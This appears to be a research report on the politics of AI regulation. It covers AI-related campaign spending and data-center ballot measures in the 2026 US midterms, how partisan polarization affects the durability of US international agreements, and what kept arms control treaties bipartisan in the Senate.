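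Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked candidates with ties to AI money. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, which draws on technology workers and teachers' unions. One of Tomorrow Together's leaders worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage says both groups aim to make AI money a political liability and to make Democrats the party that stands up to it. In October, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance had nevertheless promised to target both parties.

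Published totals vary widely because they count different things. Gage finds that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million by November 6, using a tracker that Transformer built from federal election filings. The industry side spent $27.9 million of this, and Public First, its allies and the attack groups spent $44.4 million. These figures cover only money spent directly for or against federal candidates, and the groups had not yet filed their final reports.

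Fundraising totals are much higher. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, including Anthropic's. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million in White's headline. The industry raised far more, but the safety side and the attack groups together spent more on candidates.

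The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary. Fortune (2026) reported that Public First and other safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores for a House seat in Manhattan, while Leading the Future spent $8 million on the other side. Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed, won with 39 percent of the vote and told both companies behind the money, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Sledge puts spending on Bores at $21.3 million; the figures probably differ because Sledge's covers only the two main networks. Either way, a large share of the money went into a contest that could not divide Democrats from Republicans.

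Some ads funded by AI super PACs had no message about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". This kind of spending is closer to the insider approach than to mass mobilization. It can earn a group the gratitude of politicians in both parties without teaching voters where the parties stand on AI, but it makes the parties a little more hostile to each other in general.

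### The November results

The table lists the candidates whose results Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | **Won:** Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | **Won:** Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate). **Lost:** Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
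| Leading the Future | **Won:** Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | **Lost:** Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

Party predicts the result for 12 of these 13 candidates, all except Ricketts. Their positions on AI predict the results much less well. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by the safety network.

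Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but Leading the Future's Republicans would probably have done badly even if AI had not been an issue. Republicans were losing nearly everywhere that was competitive. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress, and Gage notes that they flipped more than 40 House seats. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Democrats also won the governorships of Texas and Ohio, that Elon Musk's pick in Texas lost, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

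The attack groups' record looks more impressive, since all ten people they targeted lost (11 if Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, is counted twice because both groups targeted him). Nine of the ten were Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80 percent chance of losing anyway (an invented figure) and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13 percent of the time. That would happen more often in a wave, which moves many races in the same direction. The groups could also choose opponents who already looked weak. A Democratic wave can't explain the loss of the tenth target, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but that is only one race.

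Measuring the money's effect would require comparing how far votes shifted in the targeted districts and in similar districts that the groups ignored. A count of wins and losses is nearly useless for this. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network boasted of winning 92 percent of its races. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

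The claim that Public First's Democrats won is true of November, but it leaves out Bores, on whom the network and its allies spent more than on anyone else. Some of the network's Republican losses had little to do with its work that fall. White records its $960,000 for Marques in Alabama as primary spending, and Marques won that primary before losing to a Democrat. Buckhout's case is similar on the industry side, because Leading the Future's $509,000 also went into the primary. The sources disagree on how much was spent for Graham in South Carolina. Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings and $4.8 million in press reports, while White counted nearly $4.1 million.

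### Data centers on the ballot

Local votes on data centers are better evidence of what people thought, because the ballot questions carried no party labels. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) counted 41 measures, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois, and voters went against the industry in 40 of them. In *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*, Teale (2026) also found only one success for data centers, which Gage identifies as a vote in Harwood, North Dakota.

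Voters in four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and voters in five others banned them outright. Several of the nine towns, including Piqua and Upper Sandusky, are in strongly Republican counties, so many Republicans must have voted for the bans. In the national poll, by contrast, only 43 percent of Republicans wanted to limit data center construction. These towns were not typical, since opponents there were already organized. People may also object to a noisy building near their home without wanting national limits.

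Democratic candidates for the Senate used data centers to attack their Republican opponents. Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted, called him "the face of data centers," and Annie Andrews beat Graham in South Carolina after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline." A Republican in Piqua, Ohio, could vote for a local ban on data centers and for Husted on the same day. If Democrats keep winning with this message, such voters will increasingly hear that opposing data centers is a Democratic position.

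These votes are also weak evidence of concern over AI safety. Trapnell reports that voters worried about electricity, water, land and noise. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so someone concerned only about their power bill could have given that answer. A town that bans a data center may also just move it to the next county. Campaigners who want to slow AI development have found a popular cause in opposing data centers, but it won't necessarily lead people to support an agreement on advanced AI.

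### Why cross-party spending may leave allies in one party

Public First tried to build support in both parties, but among the candidates in the table, four Democrats and one Republican it backed are now in Congress. It could have split its money evenly and had the same result, because the candidates who most need outside help usually run in competitive seats, where a wave election defeats one party's candidates. A Republican wave would defeat the Democrats it backs in those seats.

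But the money was divided unevenly. The $19 million for Bores was more than two-fifths of everything the safety and attack groups spent. In July, Public First's Republican arm had less than $315,000 in the bank. Many of the network's donors work at AI companies, and Anthropic had quarreled publicly with the Trump administration, so some Republicans may have preferred to get their money elsewhere.

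The attack groups make cross-party work even harder. Transformer's tracker puts them in the same "pro-safety" category as Public First, and a Republican in Congress may do the same. Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost anyway, while the attack groups spent money to defeat nine Republicans. A Republican could reasonably conclude that the safety movement is Democratic, whatever Public First intended. The Republicans Leading the Future supported also lost, so the industry's help doesn't look any more valuable, but the industry did not run a separate campaign against the party.

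Backing Republicans in safe seats would be a partial answer, because the main contest there is the primary and the winner is likely to survive a bad year. Public First's one Republican success roughly fit this approach. It spent $263,000 on Ricketts in the primary, but his seat was less safe than it looked, and a cryptocurrency network spent $13.5 million to help hold it in November. The safety movement can't easily do without Republican allies. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but an AI law would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

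## How does polarization at home weaken a state's promises abroad?

A US president can join an international AI agreement without the other party's support, but the next president can leave it just as easily. New presidents from the opposing party have withdrawn the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and, twice, from the Paris climate agreement. Surveys suggest that people in allied countries trust the United States less when they think about how polarized it is, although the effect on their confidence in American promises is usually small. Whether a foreign government would still sign an AI agreement depends on how likely the opposing party is to drop it and how much the foreign government would lose if that happened.

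### Why democracies are supposed to keep their promises

Political scientists have long argued that democracies have advantages over other governments in foreign affairs. In *Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2025) argues that extreme polarization undermines these advantages, which she calls stability, credibility and reliability.

Foreign policy is stable when it changes little from one government to the next. In *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), an interview on the Democracy Works podcast, Myrick attributes this stability to a "tacit partisan truce". Each party knows it will eventually lose office, so both keep some foreign policy issues out of their election campaigns. Polarization makes this truce harder to keep, because a candidate can energize supporters by promising to undo whatever the other party's president agreed to abroad.

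Credibility, in Myrick's sense, is about signals to adversaries. An opposition party has good reason to criticize a president it thinks is bluffing, so an adversary should take a threat more seriously when both parties support it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both parties broadly supported President Biden's response, and most Republicans who disagreed wanted to do more. That agreement broke down within about a year. In *U.S. Domestic Polarization and Allied Assurance*, Dodge (2024) writes that many Republicans in Congress then refused to pass more aid without changes to immigration policy, which had little to do with Ukraine. Congress passed the aid in April 2024, but Russia had gained ground during the delay.

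Reliability means keeping commitments to allies and partners. Democratic leaders usually need a legislature or the voters to consent to a major commitment, which should make them choosier about what they promise and slower to break it. Myrick (2021), in *America Is Back—but for How Long?*, cites the political scientist Lisa Martin's finding that parliaments that took part early in European Union negotiations did more to carry out the resulting rules, even if they had been skeptical at first.

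All three advantages depend on someone at home who can stop or punish a leader for changing course. In a polarized country, legislators from the president's party are reluctant to object, and objections from the other party look like ordinary partisanship. Presidents who expect to lose a treaty vote in the Senate also turn to executive agreements and political commitments, which are easier to leave.

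A credible commitment on AI would depend mostly on stability and reliability. Myrick names three areas of foreign policy that are especially likely to become partisan: issues tied to social identity, such as migration; anything involving international institutions, which many Republicans have long distrusted; and threats that military force can't solve, such as climate change and pandemics, which Democrats have increasingly taken up. An AI agreement could fall under the last two. But Myrick also finds that foreign policy is less polarized in the United States than in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel.

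### Voters who excuse their own president

Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to invented crises with a foreign adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a response by their own party's president and disapprove of the same response by the other party's, especially if they were strong partisans.

This suggests that a president can do almost anything abroad and keep the support of about half the country, but reacting to a crisis is different from breaking a promise. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (Bäcker-Peral and Park, 2024) addresses promises more directly, with four experiments on American voters' willingness to defend South Korea, a treaty ally since the 1950s. Respondents answered on a scale from -5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

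In a March 2023 experiment, 625 voters read a few neutral facts about South Korea and then considered four conflicts with China or North Korea. Average support for helping South Korea was positive in all four, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, but Republicans were about a point below Democrats each time. Telling some respondents that South Korea was a formal ally made no clear difference in three of the conflicts and may have slightly lowered support in the other. Many people probably knew about the alliance already, so the result doesn't prove that treaties are irrelevant to voters.

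The other three experiments were part of a survey of 1,896 voters about a year earlier. In one, people read an invented news story in which Trump, Biden or a neutral expert promised to defend South Korea. Compared with the expert's promise, Trump's raised Republicans' support by more than a point and lowered Democrats' by 0.32, while Biden's raised Democrats' support by 0.36 and had no effect on Republicans'. It made no difference whether the story appeared to come from Fox News, CNN or AP.

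Bäcker-Peral and Park also had people read made-up social media posts about sending more troops. A mildly worded complaint that South Korea relied too much on American support lowered Republican support by about a point, and the phrase "ripping us off" lowered it by another half point. Democratic support barely changed. Posts that defended the deployment by appealing to duty or American values had no measurable effect on either party.

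A president who wanted to abandon a commitment could therefore probably persuade many supporters to accept the decision. But the experiment with the news story shows that Republican voters will support a foreign commitment when a Republican leader defends it, even if that leader has often complained about allies. None of the four experiments tested whether voters would punish a president for breaking a promise. Bäcker-Peral and Park acknowledge earlier work by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, who found that a formal alliance makes failing to defend another country more politically damaging among supporters of both parties.

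### The Iran nuclear deal

In March 2015, while President Obama's negotiators were discussing limits on Iran's nuclear program, 47 of the 54 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders. Senator Tom Cotton's office published the text in *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*. The senators pointed out that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain "well beyond then—perhaps decades." They said they would treat any deal that Congress had not approved as a personal agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen."

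Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter propaganda and said that revoking the deal would violate international law (Rome 2015, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*). His legal claim was doubtful, since the United States regarded the deal as a non-binding political commitment. He had a stronger argument, quoted by Myrick, that the letter "undermines the credibility of thousands of such mere executive agreements" with other governments.

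Many people in the White House at first expected moderate Republicans to support the Iran nuclear deal. Myrick explains that the deal then became an issue in the contest for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination, where candidates gained by opposing Obama. Obama concluded the deal in July 2015 without bipartisan support. Trump left it in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, as Republican senators had said a later president could. The split over the deal began in Congress and the presidential primaries before Trump took office, without a mass movement for the deal to provoke it.

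When Biden tried to revive the Iran nuclear deal in 2021, Iran's first priority was to make sure that the United States could not leave again under the next president, according to *Iran's Priorities at Nuclear Talks*, an explainer from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Iranians discussed asking Biden for a written promise to stay in the deal while in office, or asking the Senate to ratify it as a treaty. Biden's officials replied that they could not guarantee what another president would do, USIP reported. In November 2021, Ali Shamkhani, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Biden was "lacking authority" to give guarantees, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Shamkhani*.

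The talks never restored the deal. The missing guarantee was one reason, but the two sides also disagreed about which sanctions to lift and who should act first. The case still clearly illustrates the fourth link in the worry about mass campaigns, because a foreign government expected the United States to reverse itself and said so during the negotiations.

In February 2026, Trump and Israel went to war with Iran, partly, Trump said, to stop it from getting a nuclear bomb. Lee's *Interim US-Iran deal leaves the thorniest issue still to be negotiated* (2026) reported in June that a preliminary agreement set aside 60 days for nuclear talks and offered Iran financial incentives for meeting certain benchmarks. Members of both parties in Congress doubted that it would work. Trump and Iran's president signed it at Versailles with nuclear oversight still unresolved (Liebergen, *US-Iran agreement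 signed; key issues remain unresolved as negotiations advance*, 2026). By November, Trump wanted an Iran agreement that would last through changes of American leadership (EconoTimes, *Trump Says Iran Deal Should Bind Future U.S. Presidents*, 2026), which is much the same guarantee that Iran had asked Biden for.

A government that expects a promise to be short-lived may still accept it if the benefits come early and it can undo its own concessions. Iran signed the nuclear deal in 2015, four months after 47 US senators had told its leaders that the next president could cancel it. Iran received sanctions relief from January 2016 and kept the ability to enrich uranium, and it expanded enrichment again after the United States left the deal.

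### In and out of the Paris Agreement

Every change of party in the White House since 2016 has reversed American policy on the Paris Agreement. Obama joined by executive agreement in 2016, knowing that nearly all Republican senators and some Democrats would have rejected a treaty. Trump announced a withdrawal in June 2017. Biden began rejoining on his first day in office in January 2021, and Trump ordered another exit on the first day of his second term in January 2025.

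The agreement's exit terms slowed this down. No country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and it then had to wait another year. Trump's first withdrawal therefore became final only on November 4, 2020, the day after the election he lost, and the United States was formally outside for 107 days. The three-year restriction had expired by 2025, so the second withdrawal took only a year. Domestic climate policy changed much faster than membership did. Trump began to undo Obama's policies long before the first exit was final.

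Biden told Congress in April 2021 that foreign leaders kept telling him, "We see America is back, but for how long?" Yet no other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement during Trump's first term. This is only modest evidence that partners tolerate American reversals. Countries had set their own targets under the agreement, so they had few concessions to take back, whereas members of an AI agreement with binding limits would have more.

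Trump made all three of these exits, which makes it harder to blame polarization in general. He is not the only Republican to have dropped a Democratic president's climate commitment, since George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 after Bill Clinton's administration had signed it. But the Senate had never ratified Kyoto, and the United States had not joined it. Myrick thinks the deeper cause is the growing distance between the parties, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Will America Be Back?* likewise argues that allies should not treat Trump's foreign policy as a temporary lapse. Seeing whether a later Republican president keeps or drops a Democratic president's agreement would provide better evidence than any now available.

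### What people in other countries expect

Agreements that other governments never proposed because they distrusted the United States are difficult to count, so researchers have asked foreign citizens what they expect. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, surveyed about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. Some first read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy (ideological polarization), and others that Americans increasingly disliked members of the other party (affective polarization). A control group of 843 read neither. Everyone then responded to six statements on a seven-point scale.

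The table gives the control group's average and the effect of reading about policy disagreements. Myrick reversed the scores for negative statements, so a higher number always means a better opinion of the United States. The midpoint of the scale is 4.

| Opinion of the United States | Control group | Effect of reading about policy disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Would come to Britain's aid | 4.75 | -0.13 |
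| Maintains its commitments to foreign countries | 3.24 | -0.03 |
| Britain should join it in future agreements | 4.33 | -0.18* |
| Will be a reliable partner in future | 3.85 | -0.22* |
| Does what is right in international politics | 3.29 | -0.20* |
| Britain should look to it for leadership | 3.10 | -0.17 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

Myrick concludes that polarization does more damage to future agreements than to existing ones. British people expected the United States to defend them, and reading about polarization did not significantly change that. But those who read about it were less willing to enter new agreements with the United States. That result matters most for AI because the main AI agreements have yet to be made.

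The contrast between old and new commitments is weaker than it sounds, though. The effect on expecting American help (-0.13) is nearly as large as the effect on wanting future agreements (-0.18), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Most British respondents in the control group already thought that the United States no longer maintained its existing commitments, and reading about polarization did not make this opinion worse.

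All the effects are small, at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Reading about policy disagreements made people 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner. The effects may be small partly because participants read only a few sentences in a survey, and British people had already seen a lot of American politics in the news. Reading that Americans disliked the other party had no statistically significant effect on any of the six answers. Foreigners seem to worry more about whether the next government will want something different than about how much Americans dislike each other.

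Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, ran a larger experiment in August 2024 with about 6,000 people in Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined the US government in 2028. The researchers randomly varied the president's party, whether the president was moderate or very partisan, which party controlled Congress, and whether the public was highly polarized. They asked respondents how favorably they would view this government and whether it would prevent attacks on the United States and its allies.

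A highly polarized public lowered the share of people with a favorable view of the United States by 17.6 percentage points, the largest effect in the experiment. A very partisan president lowered it by 14.6 points, and divided government, in which the president's party does not control Congress, by 8.7. The effects on trust in American protection were much smaller. Polarization reduced the share who thought the United States would keep its promise of nuclear protection by 5.3 points, and the share who expected it to prevent a nuclear attack on NATO by 2.8. Many people evidently dislike a polarized United States but still believe it would defend its allies.

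The president's party made no significant difference to how favorably people viewed the government or to any of the five measures of trust in its protection. Democratic control of Congress raised favorability by 4.1 points but had little effect on trust. A smaller repeat of the study in the United States and Britain in June 2025, after Trump returned to office, produced similar results. If these answers are a good guide, electing a president from the more internationalist party would not be enough to restore foreign confidence.

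The exact figures are uncertain. The main analysis pools Americans with the four foreign publics and bases its margins of error on differences among only five countries, too few to estimate those margins well. Respondents also read definitions of polarization and partisanship just before the questions, which may have suggested to them that both ought to matter.

These surveys asked ordinary citizens, but governments sign agreements. Dodge's interviews with experts in allied countries partly fill this gap. The experts said polarization made them expect unpredictable American decisions and doubt American protection. Allies have responded by building contacts in both parties, moving much of the coordination of Ukraine aid to NATO, and discussing alternatives to American nuclear weapons. They have also raised defense spending, though Dodge thinks Russia is probably the main reason. A government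 hedging in the same way against an American exit from an AI agreement might sign it but keep its chips, data centers and research teams ready.

The largest gap in this evidence, for a decision about a mass campaign on AI, is that no experiment has yet tested how foreigners react when a country's parties disagree about AI in particular. The experiments measured the effect of polarization in general. The United States will be highly polarized with or without a campaign, so other governments will trust its promises somewhat less in either case, but a campaign might change whether the parties disagree about AI. Even agreement among voters would not guarantee that the country keeps its promises, since it retreated from AI safety commitments in 2025 when the public was not divided on the issue.

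### When is a promise worth relying on?

The opposing party's position strongly affects how long an AI agreement is likely to last. Suppose that one party signs an agreement and would never leave it, while the other party opposes it. The opposed party wins half of presidential elections and, whenever it wins, leaves the agreement with probability r. Each election then has an r/2 chance of leading to an exit, so the agreement survives n elections with probability (1 - r/2)^n.

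The values of r in the table are invented.

| Chance that the opposed party leaves after winning (r) | Survives 1 election | Survives 3 elections | Survives 5 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 61% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 22% | 8% |

Compared with staying out, a partner that signs gains B if the agreement holds and loses C if it collapses. In an AI agreement, C might be how far a country falls behind by holding back its own companies for several years before American companies return to full speed. If the agreement survives with probability p, the partner's expected gain is pB and its expected loss is (1 - p)C. Signing is worthwhile if pB is larger than (1 - p)C, which means p must be above C/(B + C).

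A partner with as much to lose as to gain would therefore sign only if the agreement had a better than 50 percent chance of surviving. Over three elections, it would sign if r were 0.3 but refuse if r were 0.5. If a campaign's only effect were to raise r from 0.3 to 0.5, the United States would lose this partner. A partner that stood to gain three times as much as it could lose would need only a 25 percent chance and would sign in both cases. At r = 0.8, a partner would sign only if its possible gain were more than 3.6 times its possible loss. At r = 0.1, it could accept a possible loss almost six times as large as the gain.

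The same increase in division can therefore do great harm or none, depending on the starting value of r and what the partner has at stake. A cross-party campaign could also lower r by building support for keeping the agreement among the opposed party's own supporters.

The record gives only a rough idea of r. Republicans opposed both the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, and each time they won the presidency, they withdrew from whichever of the two the country was still in. This would put r close to 1 for agreements that partisan. But people remember these cases because they ended badly. As Zarif pointed out, the United States has thousands of executive agreements, and most attract no attention when the White House changes party.

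The formula also treats each new administration's decision as independent of earlier ones, but a party that has once decided to keep an agreement will probably keep it again. If there were instead an 80 percent chance that the opposed party would always leave and a 20 percent chance that it would always stay, the agreement's chance of surviving three elections would be 30 percent, compared with 22 percent in the table. The formula leaves out the possibility that the signing party will return to office and rejoin, as Biden did with Paris. It also leaves out the benefit a partner usually gets before an agreement collapses, as Iran did.

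Negotiators can reduce what a partner loses if the agreement fails. They can schedule benefits before the next election, let partners suspend their own limits as soon as the United States leaves, or require a long notice period before any country withdraws. These terms don't win over the party that opposes the agreement, but they let a partner accept a lower chance that the agreement will survive.

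### When opposition at home helps a negotiator

Disagreement at home can also be useful in a negotiation. Myrick explains that a president who faces a skeptical Congress can truthfully tell the other side that legislators will reject the current draft and pass only a better one. On this view, some opposition to an AI agreement would help American negotiators get stricter terms from other countries.

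The Iran talks began with opposition of this kind. In March 2014, a year before Cotton's letter, members of both parties wrote to Obama demanding tough terms. USIP's *Congress Warns Iran in Letters to Obama* quotes a letter from 23 senators, led by the Democrat Carl Levin, calling on Iran to dismantle parts of its nuclear program. Obama's negotiators could show such letters to Iran as evidence of what Congress would accept.

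Cotton's letter was much less useful to them. The 47 senators wrote to Iran and named no concession that would win their votes, so Iran could reasonably conclude that giving up more would not make the deal last longer. In the formula, opposition helps when a concession by the partner lowers r. If r stays high whatever the partner offers, the partner has a reason to offer less, because it expects to lose what it gets in return.

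The tactic also works only if Congress can reject the agreement. Once a president plans to use an executive agreement, warning that the Senate will reject the draft is no longer much of a threat, although a later president could still withdraw. Polarization encourages presidents to use executive agreements, so they lose some bargaining power and their commitments become somewhat less durable.

Domestic opposition to an AI agreement could strengthen or weaken a president's negotiating position. Republican senators who refused to support limits without inspections of Chinese data centers would strengthen a Democratic president's case for inspections, if China believed inspections would win their votes. If those senators said they would oppose anything the president signed, China would have little reason to let inspectors in.

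## What kept US arms control partly bipartisan?

Between 1963 and 2003, the US Senate approved twelve major arms control agreements with Moscow, each with at least 80 of 100 votes. American politicians argued fiercely about the Soviet Union for much of that time, but presidents built these majorities by winning over the military and a few senators whom others trusted on defense, usually while the public paid little attention. This approach broke down in 1999, when nearly every Republican senator voted against a ban on nuclear tests. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, passed in 2010 with the votes of only a third of Republican senators and expired in February 2026.

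### How the parties voted

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists the main arms control agreements since 1945 and each party's support for them. The table uses the paper's percentages but follows Senate records where dates or totals differ. The paper's text and table disagree on two treaties. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) gives the Moscow Treaty vote as 95 to 0 in March 2003, not 94 to 0 in 2002. Roll Call (2010) reported the New START vote as 71 to 26, not 71 to 24. The party split for that vote comes from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*.

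| Agreement | President who signed it | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (D) | 80–19, 1963 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty | Johnson (D) | 88–0, 1967 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Johnson (D) | 83–15, 1969 | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Nixon (R) | 88–2, 1972 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Nixon (R) | 88–2, 1972 | 96% | 100% |
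| SALT II | Carter (D) | No vote | – | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Reagan (R) | 93–5, 1988 | 98% | 91% |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Nixon (R) | 98–0, 1990 | 100% | 100% |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Ford (R) | 98–0, 1990 | 100% | 100% |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 90–4, 1991 | 100% | 90% |
| START I | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6, 1992 | 98% | 88% |
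| START II | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4, 1996 | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (D) | 48–51, 1999 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0, 2003 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Obama (D) | 71–26, 2010 | 100% | 33% |

*Percentages count only senators who voted yes or no.*

Every agreement that a Republican president signed won at least 88 percent of each party's votes. Which president signed a treaty seems to have mattered more than who was in office when the Senate voted. In January 1996, when Bill Clinton was president and Republicans controlled the Senate, 91 percent of Republican senators voted for START II, which George H. W. Bush had signed. Less than four years later, 7 percent of them voted for the test ban treaty that Clinton had signed.

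In the 1960s, though, at least three quarters of Republican senators voted for each of the three treaties signed by Democratic presidents. *Polarization and US Foreign Policy* (Friedrichs and Tama, 2024) cites research by Florian Böller which found that presidents became less able to win Senate approval for international agreements as Republican politicians grew more conservative. The table can't show when Republicans began to turn against Democrats' treaties, because between 1969 and 1999 the Senate never voted on a major arms treaty with Moscow that a Democrat had signed. SALT II was the only candidate, and Jimmy Carter gave up on it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

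### The military's approval

Most senators can't judge whether a limit on missiles or nuclear tests is safe, so the opinion of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, carries a lot of weight. *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984) describes how this shaped the first treaty in the table. John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not persuade the Joint Chiefs, and he did not believe the Senate would approve a treaty without their support. He settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

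Kennedy won the military's support by making concessions in the content of the treaty. It protected the environment, but in Miller's judgment it did little to restrain the superpowers' weapons programs. Miller thinks the Joint Chiefs have usually supported treaties after a president signs them because such bargains have already changed the parts they disliked. Their approval is also less independent than it looks because presidents can often appoint officers who share their views, as Kreps and colleagues point out.

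An AI agreement would probably involve a similar trade-off. Defense officials could reassure senators that the limits were safe, but they would have strong reasons to seek an exemption for military systems before doing so.

### Security advantage and verification

Early supporters of arms control presented it as self-interest and an extension of military strategy, not as goodwill. Similar arguments helped pass the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban that is not in the table, in 1997. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008) notes that American law already required the country to destroy its chemical weapons, so the treaty would mostly take such weapons away from others. Former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs told senators that it would make chemical attacks on American soldiers less likely. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. Democrats held only 45 seats, so at least 29 Republicans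 voted for it.

Supporters also had to show that the United States could catch the other side cheating. Richard Nixon signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, and Gerald Ford signed a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976. The Senate approved neither until 1990, after American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on better ways to measure explosions and on inspections at test sites. Both treaties then passed with no votes against. The end of the Cold War must have helped too, but the new terms also addressed senators' doubts that the old ones were enforceable.

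Senators did not always insist on verification. The Moscow Treaty relied on inspections under an older agreement, and John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered." The Senate still approved it unanimously. Complaints about verification may sometimes have been a respectable way to express distrust of Moscow or of the president who made the deal.

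### Senators whom colleagues followed

During the SALT II debate, Senator Lawton Chiles said that most senators had no time to become experts on everything, "so you look around for somebody you can trust." Kreps and colleagues, who quote him, find that the most useful endorsements came from defense specialists with a reputation for caution. Henry Jackson, a Democrat deeply suspicious of the Soviet Union, was a crucial supporter of Kennedy's test ban. Forty years later, in his *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Moscow Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions*, Bush (2003) thanked Republican Richard Lugar and Democrat Joe Biden for securing the unanimous vote.

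These endorsements were elite cues, but their audience was other senators. Few voters heard them, so few learned which side their party was supposed to be on.

The Senate also tried to involve its members before a president signed a treaty. In 1985 its leaders created the Arms Control Observer Group, senators from both parties who traveled to Geneva and received briefings from American negotiators. Senators could raise objections while negotiators could still address them, and those who had followed the talks could later explain the treaty to colleagues. GovInfo's *Arms Control*, an index of congressional business, lists an October 1992 resolution to extend the group.

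The group's effect is hard to measure. It observed the talks that led to the INF Treaty and START I, but Republican presidents signed both, and the Senate might have approved them by similar margins without the group. Senators who are involved early can also still ask for more once the president has signed.

Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, worked with Lugar on a program that did not need a treaty. In the fall of 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up, with nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. Nunn had just dropped a broader aid plan because colleagues feared voters would resent sending money to Moscow. He and Lugar then proposed using part of the defense budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, and presented this as protection for Americans, not foreign aid. Voteview's *Key Vote 102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274* records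 that the Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8 on November 25. The Senate approved the treaty on conventional forces in Europe the same day, according to U.S. Senate records.

The Nunn-Lugar program helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus remove all the nuclear weapons on their territory. It needed money every year, so either party could have ended it quietly. Congress kept funding it under presidents of both parties, perhaps because it had respected defenders in both and each destroyed missile was an obvious gain for American security.

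### The test ban defeat of 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, as Kennedy had wanted. In September 1996, Clinton became the first leader to sign it. Supporters argued that it would preserve America's lead by making it harder for Russia and China to develop better weapons, and polls showed overwhelming public support. But Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused to let the treaty out of committee until Clinton submitted two other agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol.

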